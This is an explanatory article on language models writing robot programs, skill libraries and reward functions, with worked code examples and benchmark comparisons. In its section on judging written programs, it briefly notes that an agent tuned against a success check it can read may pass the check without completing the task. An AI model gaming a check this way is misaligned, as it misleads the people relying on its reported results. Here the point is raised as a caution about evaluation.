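# Programs written by language models as controllers, skills and reward functions for agents and robots

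## What are written controllers, skill libraries and reward functions?

Large language models are neural networks trained on text that can write computer programs as well as prose. Since about 2022, roboticists have used them to program robot arms, walking robots, drones and video game characters. The model can write a controller, which is a program that reads the sensors and commands the movements. It can also build a library of routines for later programs to reuse, or write a reward function, which is a scoring rule used to train a second neural network to move. The best-known early systems are Code as Policies (controllers for robot arms), Voyager (a skill library for the game Minecraft) and Eureka (reward functions for simulated robots). By 2026 the programmer was often a coding agent, which is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises the code in a loop.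 The agent works inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and feedback.

The main rival approach uses a single large network, rather than a written program, to turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes robot learning as splitting into two bets, one on competence stored in a network's weights and the other on competence stored as code that an agent writes and refines.

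### One task, three kinds of code

Take an arm with a gripper, a camera that also measures distance, and a table with a red block and a bowl on it. The instruction is "put the red block in the bowl". Whatever maps the sensor readings to the arm's next movement is called a policy, whether it is a program or a network. When a language model writes a program that fills this role, the result is policy code. A simplified version for the block might run:

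```python
grasp_pos, grasp_rot = sample_grasp_pose("red block")
bowl_pos, _, _ = get_object_pose("bowl")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(grasp_pos, grasp_rot)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(grasp_pos + [0, 0, 0.20], grasp_rot)   # lift 20 cm
goto_pose(bowl_pos + [0, 0, 0.15], grasp_rot)    # above the bowl
open_gripper()
```

The functions in this sketch are primitives, ready-made pieces that policy code can call. Their names follow those that *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave to language models when testing their robot programming. Each primitive depends on a good deal of other software. For example, `get_object_pose` relies on a perception module, which turns the camera picture into facts about objects. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the bowl, and geometry turns those pixels into positions. A pixel in column u, at measured depth z, lies (u − c)·z/f to the side of the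 camera's axis, where c is the image's centre column and f is the focal length in pixels.

`goto_pose` uses two more components that the caller doesn't see. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper at the block. For the seven-jointed arm in CaP-X, the solver takes a target position and orientation and returns seven angles. A motion planner then finds a path from the current angles to those angles that keeps the forearm from hitting the bowl. A function that bundles a whole sub-task, such as `goto_pose`, is called a high-level primitive, while a function for one basic operation, such as solving for the joint angles, is a low-level primitive.

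Policy code can also react to what happens during a task. One program that Fu and colleagues reprint estimates the height of a red cube after a lift. If the cube is above 15 centimetres, the code counts the lift as a success. Otherwise it opens the gripper, backs away, looks again and repeats the grasp. These branches run without calling the language model again. A program that is complete before the robot starts, and runs without the language model that wrote it, is a frozen program. A runtime agent, by contrast, stays in control during the task and writes new code as it goes.

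If the pick-and-place routine works, the agent can save it under a name, with the object and the container as arguments, and call it again when a later instruction concerns a blue block. The saved routine is a skill, and a store of such routines is a skill library. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, define a skill as a unit of validated experience, and note that it usually has to pass an acceptance test before it enters the store. Skills can be as simple as the nine functions in the CaP-X library, which come from programs that had succeeded. Most of them convert between pixels, points and rotations, and one picks the best-scoring grasp among those that approach an object nearly straight from above. Jena and colleagues count five senses of "skill" in the literature, from a hidden variable inside a network to a product on a marketplace, and find that only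 skills in the sense of code are readable, adaptable and composable at once.

The third contribution leaves the movements out of the code entirely. Here the language model writes a formula that scores each moment of behaviour, for instance

r = −d(gripper, block) − d(block, bowl) + 10 · [block in bowl],

where d is a distance and the last term pays out only when the block is in the bowl. Reinforcement learning does the rest. A neural network starts out flailing, collects a score at every step, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights so that movements which led to high totals become more likely. Formally the algorithm looks for weights that maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, the sum of the rewards over time, with a factor γ just below 1 that makes later reward count for less. A network may need an enormous number of attempts at the block, so the training mostly happens in simulation: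 a physics program computes how arm, block and bowl would move, and nothing breaks when the gripper hits the table. Carrying the finished network over to a physical arm is sim-to-real transfer, and success there is a separate matter.

The rival network from the opening is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. For the block task, it takes the current image and the instruction as input, outputs the next short stretch of motion, then repeats with a new image. Jena and colleagues describe the common design as a vision-language backbone that encodes the scene and instruction, joined to an action head that turns the encoding into motor commands. VLAs learn mainly from recordings of robots doing tasks. One pooled collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. VLAs are the leading example of end-to-end neural policies, which are networks that run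 straight from sensor input to motor commands. A network trained on a written reward is also an end-to-end policy if it runs this way.

A language model can also steer the arm directly, choosing one gripper position at a time without writing a program. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra placed a block this way in 19 of 20 trials, at an average of 2.5 minutes per trial. That success rate is impressive, but the trials were slow because the model has to look and reason before every motion. Much of the practical case for code is that it avoids this delay, since a written routine can approach, grasp, move and release an object without stopping to consult the model.

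### What does the acting

With written controllers and skill libraries, the robot runs the code that the language model wrote. A stored skill is policy code that another program calls. A reward function is used only during training, and the robot then runs the trained policy without it. Jena and colleagues write of this approach that "what ships is still weights", and they rate the reward code as readable but the trained policy as opaque.

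People can sometimes find a mistake in a robot's program by reading it. Fu and colleagues asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write a program to stack a red cube on a green one. The program looked up both cubes, computed a point 5 centimetres above the green cube, moved the gripper there and opened it. It never picked up the red cube, an error anyone reading the code can spot before the robot moves. After further training on the outcomes of its own programs, the model wrote code that grasps the red cube first and sets the height from the measured sizes of the two cubes. On a physical arm, success rose from 3 of 25 trials to 19 of 25, compared with 21 for a program written by a person.

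The reward above can't be read this way. It rewards closeness and getting the block into the bowl, but it doesn't specify whether the trained network grips the block from above or from the side, how fast it moves, or whether it shoves the block up over the rim. To find out what the network does, someone has to train it and then run it. Li and colleagues say that testing an action program takes one episode, which lasts seconds to minutes, whereas testing a reward function can take a full training run.

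This contrast is not entirely clean, because a reward function doesn't always train a network. In a system called Language to Rewards, the language model sets the terms of a reward and a conventional optimiser computes movements that score well under it, so the code takes effect within the same episode. Policy code, meanwhile, usually depends on components that are not written as code. In CaP-X, for example, networks find the object and propose the grasps. Fu, Wei and colleagues state in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) that raw perception and the physical state of the world are not themselves code, although code can act on estimates of them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) criticises Code as Policies and its successors on this point. Their programs accept the boxes, masks and poses from perception without checking them, errors compound along the program, and the accuracy of the primitives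 limits performance however the calls are arranged. A reader of the block program can therefore confirm that it will send the robot to wherever the perception module places the red block, but not that the block is actually there.

Some systems combine these roles. Li and colleagues describe ELEVATE, a system for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. When a task program keeps failing because the robot lacks some whole-body movement, the coding agent writes a reward function, uses it to train a new controller in simulation, and then calls that controller from the program. A person can follow the order of the steps by reading the code, but can't see how the new controller produces the movement.

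### What the language model takes over

Engineers were controlling robots with explicit programs decades before language models, and Fu and colleagues cite work on this from as early as 1971. They describe an engineer who breaks a goal into sub-tasks, connects perception modules to control modules, and handles failures and unusual cases through trial and error and explicit logic. In the block example, the engineer chooses the grasp height, notices that the gripper sometimes knocks the bowl, and adds a line of code to prevent it.

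Task-and-motion planning automates part of this. A task planner works out the order of steps from a description of what each action requires and changes. For example, picking something up requires an empty gripper and leaves it full. A geometric planner checks that the arm can carry out each step. If a cup sits in the bowl, the combined system can infer that the cup must be moved first, look for a reachable place to put it, and try another order if there isn't one. People still have to supply the action descriptions, object models and perception.

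Fu and colleagues say this tradition is highly interpretable and guarantees geometric precision, but relies on human expertise, takes time, and tends to produce results that fit one task and are hard to extend to open-ended environments. They describe VLAs as impressive on tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as folding shirts, but hard to interpret, and weak when the environment, robot or task length changes unless someone collects more data. They propose keeping the explicit program but having a coding agent write it instead of an engineer.

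In CaP-X, seven of the paper's own authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote and debugged scripts that averaged 88.5% success. None of the twelve language models in the study matched that when it had to write its program in a single attempt, though the comparison is hard on the models because the people could revise their work. The evidence comparing language models with automated planners has shifted in the models' favor. Li and colleagues report that Mendez-Mendez (2025) tested language models inside task-and-motion planning, across 16 algorithms and 13,750 evaluations, and found lower success and longer planning times than with engineered systems. They also report that Merler and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write whole programs, then ran those programs unchanged on unseen cases. In the 16 environments where a planner was available, the agents'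 programs averaged 56% to 95% success, depending on the agent, while the planners averaged 47%. The later study used newer models and had them write a complete solver in advance instead of supplying one part of an existing one. Both changes probably helped, but the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

### How to judge a written program

One measure is how often programs succeed compared with neural policies, but the two are seldom tested under the same conditions. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) is a good example of a fair comparison. A language model develops each program over 10 training episodes, and a selection procedure picks one version. The frozen program is then tested on the same held-out episodes and with the same success metrics as the VLAs, without ever receiving the simulator's exact object positions. The headline result of Ge and colleagues is harder to interpret.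 Their system, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chooses among pre-written motion tools, averages 60.0% on five simulated tasks, which they describe as "close to" the 58.1% of the best learned policy on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard follows its own protocol, as they acknowledge, and their figure rests on only 25 episodes, so one episode is worth four percentage points and a two-point gap doesn't show which is better.

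Li and colleagues argue that readers can interpret a result only if they know how directly the program controls the motors, what judged its success, and whether the agent could see or query that judge. A program tuned against a success check that the agent can read may pass the check without completing the task.

The second measure is how a system behaves when conditions change. LIBERO-PRO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, swaps objects' starting positions or rewrites the instruction so that a different object has to move. In the block task, the bowl and the block would trade places, or the instruction would name a plate. Code is attractive here because the new target may require changing only one word, provided that the perception module can find a plate. Lighting, the gripper or the move from simulation to hardware can also change conditions, and a program that handles one of these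 changes may fail at another. The two approaches also tend to fail differently. Jena and colleagues describe policy code as brittle when perception mislabels the scene, and VLAs as prone to silently link an instruction to the wrong thing when conditions differ from their training data.

The last measure is how far people can check the program, whether by reading it, tracing what each call returned, testing it in simulation, or proving that it respects some limit. These checks establish very different things. Li and colleagues cite ViLaIn, a system that translates instructions into formal planning problems. At least 99% of its output is grammatically correct, but in its hardest domain only 58% leads to a plan that a validator accepts, before any test on a robot. Jena and colleagues rate policy code well on safety because people can inspect it before it runs and restrict it to vetted functions.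 But they also say that verifying the safety of a code skill is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can settle the question for every program, and hard in practice, because what the skill does depends on the scene it runs in.

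## How does a language model turn an instruction into a robot program?

Liang and Zeng (2022), in *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, proposed that a language model could reprogram a robot for each new task without training on robot data. The model's prompt contains a few instructions, each followed by the robot code that carries it out, and ends with a new instruction. The model continues the pattern by writing code for the new instruction.

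Other systems of the time had language models write robot plans in ordinary sentences. To move a Coke can a bit to the right, the model writes "pick up the can", "move a bit right" and "place the can", and someone must already have built a skill for moving a bit right. A program can instead read the gripper's position, add 10 centimetres to one coordinate and send the gripper there. *A Survey on Robotics with Foundation Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) places code between formal planning languages, which are precise but limit what the model can express, and everyday language, which can express almost anything but needs a sophisticated controller to carry it out.

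### What the model reads and writes

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained to write code. Their prompts contain import statements, which tell the model what functions it can call, and worked examples, which pair an instruction with correct code. Each instruction is a comment, a line starting with `#` that Python ignores. Here is a prompt in their format, with invented objects:

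```python
import numpy as np
from utils import get_pos, put_first_on_second

objs = ['white cup', 'white plate']
# set the white cup on the white plate.
put_first_on_second('white cup', 'white plate')
# shift the white plate to the left.
new_pos = get_pos('white plate') + [-0.3, 0]
put_first_on_second('white plate', new_pos)

objs = ['red block', 'blue bowl', 'green bowl', 'yellow bowl']
# put the red block in the nearest bowl.
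```

The last comment is the new instruction. The model's only information about the table is a list of object names. The two imported functions are its primitives. `get_pos` uses an object detector to return an object's position on the table. `put_first_on_second` picks up the first object and puts it on the second, or at a given position. The functions come without documentation, so the model has to infer what they do from their names and the examples. Liang and colleagues found that specific names gave more consistent code, and that bugs in the examples led to faulty programs.

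After the last comment, the model might write:

```python
bowls = [name for name in objs if 'bowl' in name]
target = get_nearest(bowls, 'red block')
put_first_on_second('red block', target)
```

Nobody has written `get_nearest`, and a program that calls a missing function normally crashes. Liang and colleagues allow these calls on purpose. Before anything runs, their software parses the program, looks for functions that don't exist, and calls the model again with a separate prompt for writing functions. The reply might be:

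```python
def get_nearest(names, ref_name):
    ref_pos = get_pos(ref_name)
    positions = np.array([get_pos(name) for name in names])
    dists = np.linalg.norm(positions - ref_pos, axis=1)
    return names[np.argmin(dists)]
```

If the new function calls another missing one, the software repeats the procedure until every function exists, a process called hierarchical code generation. In one of the paper's examples, the program needed the sizes of some blocks, so the model wrote a function to compute the area of an object's bounding box. That function called another whose name ended in `bbox_xyxy`. The prompt didn't explain what this returned, but the model correctly inferred from the name that it returned the coordinates of two opposite corners. Later programs can call functions that the model wrote earlier.

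Before running the program, the software rejects any code with import statements, calls to `exec` or `eval`, or names that start with two underscores. This blocks some ways a program could misuse the computer, but it doesn't check whether the robot will move safely or do what the person wanted. Ge and colleagues note that some later variants also rewrite the program between runs.

### Tracing the program

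Suppose the detector places the red block at (0.40, 0.10), in metres from a corner of the table. The first line of the program keeps the three names that contain "bowl". `get_nearest` then looks up each bowl's position, subtracts the block's position from it, and computes the length of the difference, √(Δx² + Δy²).

| Bowl | Position | Difference from the block | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0.70, 0.50) | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 |
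| Green | (0.45, 0.22) | (0.05, 0.12) | 0.13 |
| Yellow | (0.20, −0.11) | (−0.20, −0.21) | 0.29 |

So `dists` holds [0.50, 0.13, 0.29]. `np.argmin` returns the position of the smallest number, which is 1 because Python counts from zero. The name at position 1 in the list of names is "green bowl", so `target` is set to that name and the last line becomes `put_first_on_second('red block', 'green bowl')`.

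On the physical arm in Liang and colleagues' tabletop demonstrations, that function moved a suction gripper above the object, lowered it until it touched something, and switched on the suction. It then moved the gripper above the target, lowered it until contact again, and released the object. In this example, the arm picks up the object at (0.40, 0.10) and releases it at (0.45, 0.22). The program doesn't need to specify any heights because the gripper stops on contact.

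The model only had to express "nearest" as a subtraction and a minimum, and Python did the arithmetic. Liang and colleagues tested how much this helps by asking the model 51 questions about objects and positions, such as which block is closest to a bowl, or where to put three points on a line between two bowls. The model got 35% right when it answered directly in words, 58% when it reasoned step by step in words, and 98% when it wrote code.

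### Vague words and feedback loops

People often leave out the numbers that a motor command needs. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot moves right at a speed of 0.1 until it sees an apple. The next instruction is to do this again, but faster, to the left and with a banana. The model writes almost the same loop with a velocity of −0.2, doubling the number for "faster" and reversing its sign for "to the left". It also replaces "apple" with "banana" in the call to the detector.

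The prompt doesn't define "faster", so the model chooses a plausible number based on the earlier code and what it learned from other programs. The code in one prompt moves a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3, and the model writes 0.1 for a block that should go "a bit to the right". These guesses can easily be wrong. In one simulated task, the robot had to place a block a vague distance from a bowl, such as "a lot" to the right. The code succeeded in 38% of trials, its lowest score on any task. Some of the failures may come from disagreement over how far "a lot" is.

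The programs can also contain feedback loops. When told to keep moving a red block right, 5 centimetres at a time, while it was left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a loop that checks both positions before every move. None of the examples in that prompt contained such a loop. If the block started at x = 0.32 and the bowl was at x = 0.45, the block would move to 0.37, 0.42 and 0.47, and the loop would then stop. If someone moved the bowl while the loop was running, the next check would use its new position.

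This loop is slow because every pass involves a full pick and place. Liang and colleagues also had the model write a faster controller for the cart-pole problem, in which a cart slides left and right to balance a pole hinged on top. The code calculates

u = kₚ·θ + k_d·θ̇,

where θ is the pole's angle from vertical, θ̇ is how fast that angle is changing, and the model set both constants to 1. The cart goes right unless u is negative, in which case it goes left. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is falling further at 0.10 radians per second, u is 0.15, so the cart moves right to get underneath it. A moment later the pole might lean 0.04 radians to the right but be swinging back at 0.09 radians per second. Then u is −0.05 and the cart moves left, even though the pole still leans right, which keeps the pole from swinging past vertical.

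The controller works only if the pole starts close to upright. The model also wrote code that moves a simulated arm to a target by setting the torque at each joint, although that code ignores gravity. Both prompts had to include hints, such as what the output should mean. Without these hints, the code could look reasonable but fail in the simulator. A harder task might also need different constants, and the method had no way to adjust them after a trial.

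A recent system, *HuGo* (2026), does make such adjustments. Its language model writes code that runs at every time step and sends commands to a humanoid robot's trained whole-body controller. The code sets where the robot stands, where it reaches and when it moves to the next stage. The model then revises the code using evaluations of earlier versions. Li and colleagues report that HuGo's programs also transfer to a physical robot.

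### How well it worked in 2022

Liang and colleagues first tested the code without a robot. They wrote 37 programming problems on robot topics, such as finding the closest point in a set or checking whether one box contains another, and graded the answers with human-written tests. The largest Codex model passed 81% when it wrote each function in one piece and 95% with hierarchical generation. A smaller Codex model improved only from 54% to 57%, so the hierarchy apparently helps much only if a model is already fairly good at coding.

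They also tested Codex on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 general programming problems. It solved 45.7% with no example prompt, 50.6% with ordinary examples and 53.0% with hierarchical generation, so the hierarchical method added only 2.4 points over ordinary examples. The model called undefined functions in only 6.5% of the problems, or about 11. The evidence for hierarchical generation is therefore weaker on general code than on the robot problems, which they chose to encourage it.

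The main robot test simulated an arm with ten coloured blocks and ten coloured bowls. Liang and colleagues compared Code as Policies with CLIPort, an end-to-end neural policy they trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The test had 14 kinds of instruction, such as stacking all the blocks or putting them in bowls of matching colours, with 50 trials for each. Some trials used colours, directions or corners that were not in the prompts or training data, and the hardest also used new kinds of instruction.

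| Percentage of trials that succeeded | Code as Policies | CLIPort, stopped at success | CLIPort alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions and details | 94.3 | 85.8 | 33.0 |
| Familiar instructions, new details | 88.5 | 23.0 | 5.5 |
| New instructions and details | 71.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

CLIPort can't detect when it has finished a task. For the middle column, the simulator stopped it as soon as it succeeded, which raised its scores a great deal. For the last column, it took ten actions before the result was checked. Even when the simulator stopped it, CLIPort nearly always failed on new instructions. On familiar tasks that required spatial reasoning, though, it scored 97.3% with that help, against 89.3% for the programs.

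The programs had help too, because they got object positions from a scripted detector in the simulator. The test therefore hardly measured whether they would work with poor perception. The experiment is good evidence that language models handle new wording and new combinations of steps better than a network trained on a narrow set of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that code would beat a neural policy when both have to find the objects themselves.

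A third system, a language model that planned in ordinary sentences, helps to separate the benefit of code from the benefit of using a language model at all. It could attempt only the multi-step tasks that didn't need precise geometry. On those tasks, with familiar instructions but new colours, it succeeded in 88.0% of trials, compared with 97.6% for code and 36.8% for CLIPort. Most of the advantage over CLIPort on these tasks therefore came from the language model. Code added about 10 points and also made the geometric tasks possible. On one new task, putting blocks in bowls of a different colour, the sentence planner succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 60% for code.

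Liang and colleagues also ran the method on physical robots, but reported no success rates for them. One arm drew shapes on a whiteboard, following a series of commands such as drawing a 5-centimetre hexagon, bisecting it with a line and making both bigger. Another arm rearranged blocks, fruit and bottles, and could undo its last action because the prompt included the earlier instructions and code. A wheeled robot in an office kitchen drove in a square around a stool until it detected a banana. Liang and colleagues attribute many real-world failures to inaccurate object detection. One detector found blocks more reliably when the program used the word "square" instead of "block".

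The paper reports several limits of the method. A program can use only what the perception functions can describe, and no vision model of the time could report that a path was "bumpy". It also depends on the movement functions that people supply, which *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) still lists as a limit of current systems. The model struggled with commands much longer or more abstract than its examples, such as building a house out of blocks. It treated every instruction as possible, and nobody could know whether a program was correct before running it. The researchers tried having a language model fix bugs in the code but dropped the idea because the results were inconsistent, although coding agents in 2026 do this routinely.

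### ProgPrompt: plans with checks

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) also has a language model complete a Python-like program, but the program is a household plan made of ready-made actions such as `grab`, `open` and `putin`. The main addition is a check before an action. To put salmon in a microwave, the plan first checks that the robot is close to the salmon, and if it isn't, the robot goes to find it. Before the salmon goes in, the plan checks that the microwave is open, and if it isn't, the robot opens it. Comments in the plan name each sub-task, such as "grab salmon".

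A Code as Policies program can include checks of this kind, but ProgPrompt makes them a regular part of the plan. In the simulated home, the software sends the language model a description of the relevant objects and has it judge whether the condition holds, instead of using an ordinary Python test. The plan is complete before it runs, but running it still requires the model.

Singh and colleagues ran ten tasks five times each in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. With GPT-3 as the language model, 34% of runs met every goal. This fell to 28% without the checks, 30% without the comments and 18% without either. No run using a plan written in ordinary language met every goal. The individual effects of checks and comments are uncertain because the differences are small and there were only ten tasks, but the drop when both are missing is more convincing.

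The success rate probably understates how good the plans were, because the test accepted only one final arrangement of objects. A robot that heated the salmon and then put it on a different surface could fail. The checks also missed some problems. For example, if an object was inside a closed cabinet, the plan might not include opening the cabinet.

The system succeeded in seven of nine runs of simple sorting and placing tasks on a physical arm. Singh and colleagues left the checks out of these runs because they couldn't reliably track the state of the scene. The physical results therefore support the program-like prompts but don't show whether the checks work outside simulation.

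### VoxPoser and ReKep: code that guides a planner

In Code as Policies, the program usually specifies where the robot should go. In two later systems, the model instead writes code that scores possible movements, and a planner uses the scores to find a path. As in Language to Rewards, the scores guide the movement directly and aren't used to train a network. *Encore* (2026) describes the two systems as successors that add structure to the code's interface with the robot.

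*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the space around the robot into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells. When told to open the top drawer and watch out for the vase, GPT-4 writes code that finds the drawer handle and the vase, then fills in two maps. One map attracts the gripper towards the handle and the other repels it from the vase. Other maps can set the gripper's speed, its angle or when it closes.

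The planner gives attraction twice the weight of repulsion. Suppose a cell near the handle has an attraction of 0.9 but, because it is also near the vase, a repulsion of 0.6. Its score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. A cell slightly further from both, with values of 0.7 and 0.1, scores 1.3, so the planner chooses it and the path bends around the vase. Five times a second, the robot makes the first small movement along its path and then plans again from the latest camera data. GPT-4 doesn't need to write new code when the vase moves, because the same code can produce a new map.

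On five real tasks with ten trials each, VoxPoser succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 24% for a version of Code as Policies that had only simple functions such as moving to a position or opening the gripper. When people moved objects during the task, the success rates were 70% and 0%. These results are good evidence for the value of constant replanning and of paths that take obstacles into account. They are weaker evidence about Code as Policies in general, since better movement functions might have narrowed the difference. VoxPoser also performed poorly when a task depended on the mechanics of contact. It opened simulated doors in only 6.7% of trials at first, and in 88.3% after it learned a model of how they move.

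Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, replaced the grid with a few points on the objects. Vision models propose points such as the tip of a teapot's spout, and the software marks them with numbers on the camera image. GPT-4o then looks at the image and writes Python functions that take the points' positions and return a number. A result of zero or less means that the condition holds. A condition for pouring tea might be

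f = ‖spout − (cup + [0, 0, 0.05])‖ − 0.01,

which requires the spout to be within 1 centimetre of a spot 5 centimetres above the cup's opening. With the opening at (0.40, 0.13, 0.25) and the spout at (0.40, 0.10, 0.32), the spout is about 3.6 centimetres from that spot. The function returns about 0.026, so the condition doesn't hold yet and the solver has to move the teapot.

GPT-4o divides the task into stages. For each stage, it writes conditions that must hold at the end, such as having the spout over the cup, and conditions that must hold throughout, such as keeping the teapot upright on the way there. About ten times a second, a solver looks for movements that satisfy these conditions, using updated positions from a point tracker. If someone takes the cup out of the gripper, the system can go back to the grasping stage.

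Huang and colleagues report that ReKep succeeded in 44.3% of 70 trials on seven real tasks, including pouring tea, folding clothes and packing shoes. VoxPoser succeeded in 10.0% of trials on the same tasks, far below its 88% on the earlier ones, so success rates from different papers are a poor guide to which method is better. ReKep's success rate rose to 68.6% when people chose the points and wrote the conditions, because the models sometimes missed important points or wrote conditions about the wrong ones. Even then, almost a third of the trials failed. The point tracker caused the largest share of errors, mainly because objects and the robot's arm often blocked the camera's view.

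ReKep can repeat an earlier stage, but it can't add a new one during the task. That would require proposing new points and calling GPT-4o again, which Huang and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to do often.

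## How do agents build up skills stored as code?

Code as Policies can reuse its own functions, and *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds a system around this idea. Its agent plays Minecraft, where players dig up materials and craft tools from them. Wooden tools let a player mine stone, stone tools let a player mine iron, and iron tools let a player mine diamond. Voyager sets its own tasks, writes a program for each one, tests it in the game and keeps the programs that work. GPT-4's weights never change, so whatever the agent learns is in its stored programs and its record of past tasks.

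### Voyager's loop

Each cycle starts with the curriculum, a prompt that has GPT-4 propose the next task. The prompt lists the agent's surroundings and inventory, the tasks it has completed and failed, and the general goal of discovering as many different things as possible. The proposed task must be new but not too hard. The prompt also rules out tasks such as placing torches, because the system gets no image of the screen to confirm that they worked.

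GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt includes the available primitives, up to five stored skills, and an instruction to make the function general enough to reuse. The system runs the function in the game and returns the results, including progress messages and errors. A progress message might be that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", it got an error because that item doesn't exist, and it corrected the code to craft a wooden axe.

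Another GPT-4 prompt acts as a critic, checking the agent's state afterwards to judge whether the task succeeded. For example, if the task was to mine three logs, an inventory with two oak and two spruce logs counts as success. If the task failed, the critic suggests what to do differently and GPT-4 rewrites the function. After four failed attempts, the curriculum proposes another task, though it can return to the failed one later.

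When the critic reports success, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the function under this embedding. For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice, and the system retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match the advice and the latest feedback from the game. In 309 test retrievals, the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

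Voyager controls its Minecraft character through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that gives it the names and positions of nearby blocks and creatures, the exact contents of its inventory, and its health, so it never processes images. It acts through high-level primitives such as `mineBlock`, which finds blocks of a given type, walks to them, digs them up and collects them. A human player would have to look around, aim and hold down a mouse button. If the character dies, it comes back nearby with its inventory intact. Wang and colleagues therefore didn't compare Voyager with agents that play from screen images using a keyboard and mouse. Their experiments test planning and programming, but not perception or motor control.

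### One skill calling another

One of the skills that Wang and colleagues reprint crafts wooden planks. If the agent has no logs, it calls an earlier skill, `mineWoodLog`. This is a shortened version:

```javascript
async function craftWoodenPlanks(bot) {
  const log = LOGS.find(name => count(bot, name) > 0);
  if (!log) {
    await mineWoodLog(bot);          // an earlier skill
  }
  const planks = PLANKS[LOGS.indexOf(log)];
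  await craftItem(bot, planks, 1);
}
```

`LOGS` and `PLANKS` list the types of wood in the same order. If the agent has a birch log, `log` is "birch_log", which is at position 1 in the first list. Position 1 in the second list is "birch_planks", so the last line crafts four birch planks.

If the agent has no logs, `log` is undefined. The function calls `mineWoodLog`, which fetches a log, but doesn't check the inventory again, so `log` stays undefined. The search for it in `LOGS` returns −1, there are no planks at that position, and the crafting call fails. If the agent runs the function again, it works because the inventory now contains a log.

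The critic could easily miss this bug because it judges the result of only one run. If the agent already had a log during that run, the faulty code never executed. The fix is one line that checks the inventory again after mining. A person could find the problem by reading the function, but Voyager adds functions to its library without human review.

### How much the library helped in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of using GPT-4 as an agent: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action; Reflexion, which adds reflection on mistakes; and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into smaller goals. They adapted all three from text-based tasks to Minecraft. They ran each method three times, with up to 160 prompting rounds per run.

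Voyager found 63 different items. AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25 in its three runs, and the other two methods never found more than five. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other methods and reached each level of tools much sooner:

| Average rounds needed | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 135 | 29 | 21 |
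| Diamond tool | never | never | 102, in one run of three |

The library explains very little of the gap with AutoGPT, because Voyager was almost as fast without it up to stone tools. It may have helped with iron and diamond tools, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs and one diamond tool. Wang and colleagues also report that without the library the agent tended to stop finding new items late in a run, as one would expect if harder tasks depend more on earlier skills.

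Other parts of the system mattered more. The number of items fell by 93% when the agent got its tasks in random order, since it might have to make an advanced item before it had any tools. Without the critic, the agent spent four rounds on every task even if it had already succeeded, and the number of items fell by 73%.

To test whether the skills transfer, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass or a diamond pickaxe. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but averaged 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every time on its own and succeeded four times when it could use Voyager's library.

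This is better evidence for the library, particularly because the library helped a different agent. But the skills mostly saved time, because GPT-4 could usually work out the solution again. The tasks also overlapped with what the agent had already learned. For example, a diamond pickaxe requires an iron pickaxe, which the agent had made in all three earlier runs.

Voyager's speed also depends on the model and its prompts. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o and changed the prompts as little as possible. The agent needed 11 rounds instead of 6 for a wooden pickaxe and 19 instead of 11 for a stone one, and one run in three didn't reach iron within 30 rounds. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the original prompts suited GPT-4 better.

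### ASPIRE: learning from failed robot programs

A robot has no exact list of what it is holding, and when an attempt fails, the cause is often unclear. The camera may have picked out the wrong object, the grasp may have slipped, or the planner may have found no path. In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents diagnose these failures and save what they learned for later tasks.

ASPIRE records every call to a primitive, including its inputs, its outputs, any error, and camera images from just before and after. In one simulated household task, the robot found a radio on a table but couldn't get to it. The record showed that the perception module had located the radio correctly and that the navigation calls had failed. The program was sending the robot to within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the planner doesn't allow because of the risk of collision. The agent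 rewrote the program to try approaching from several directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

The agent then saved the general lesson instead of the whole program. An ASPIRE skill describes how to recognise a problem, when the fix applies and what to do, sometimes with a short code example. Later agents read the skill and write their own code, whereas a Voyager program can call a stored function directly. An agent can therefore adapt an ASPIRE skill to a new robot, but can also misread or ignore it.

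ASPIRE is stricter than Voyager about which skills it adds to its library. A new agent receives the proposed skill and tries the original task on some of the practice layouts. A coordinating agent adds the skill only if the new agent also succeeds and the code uses only permitted functions.

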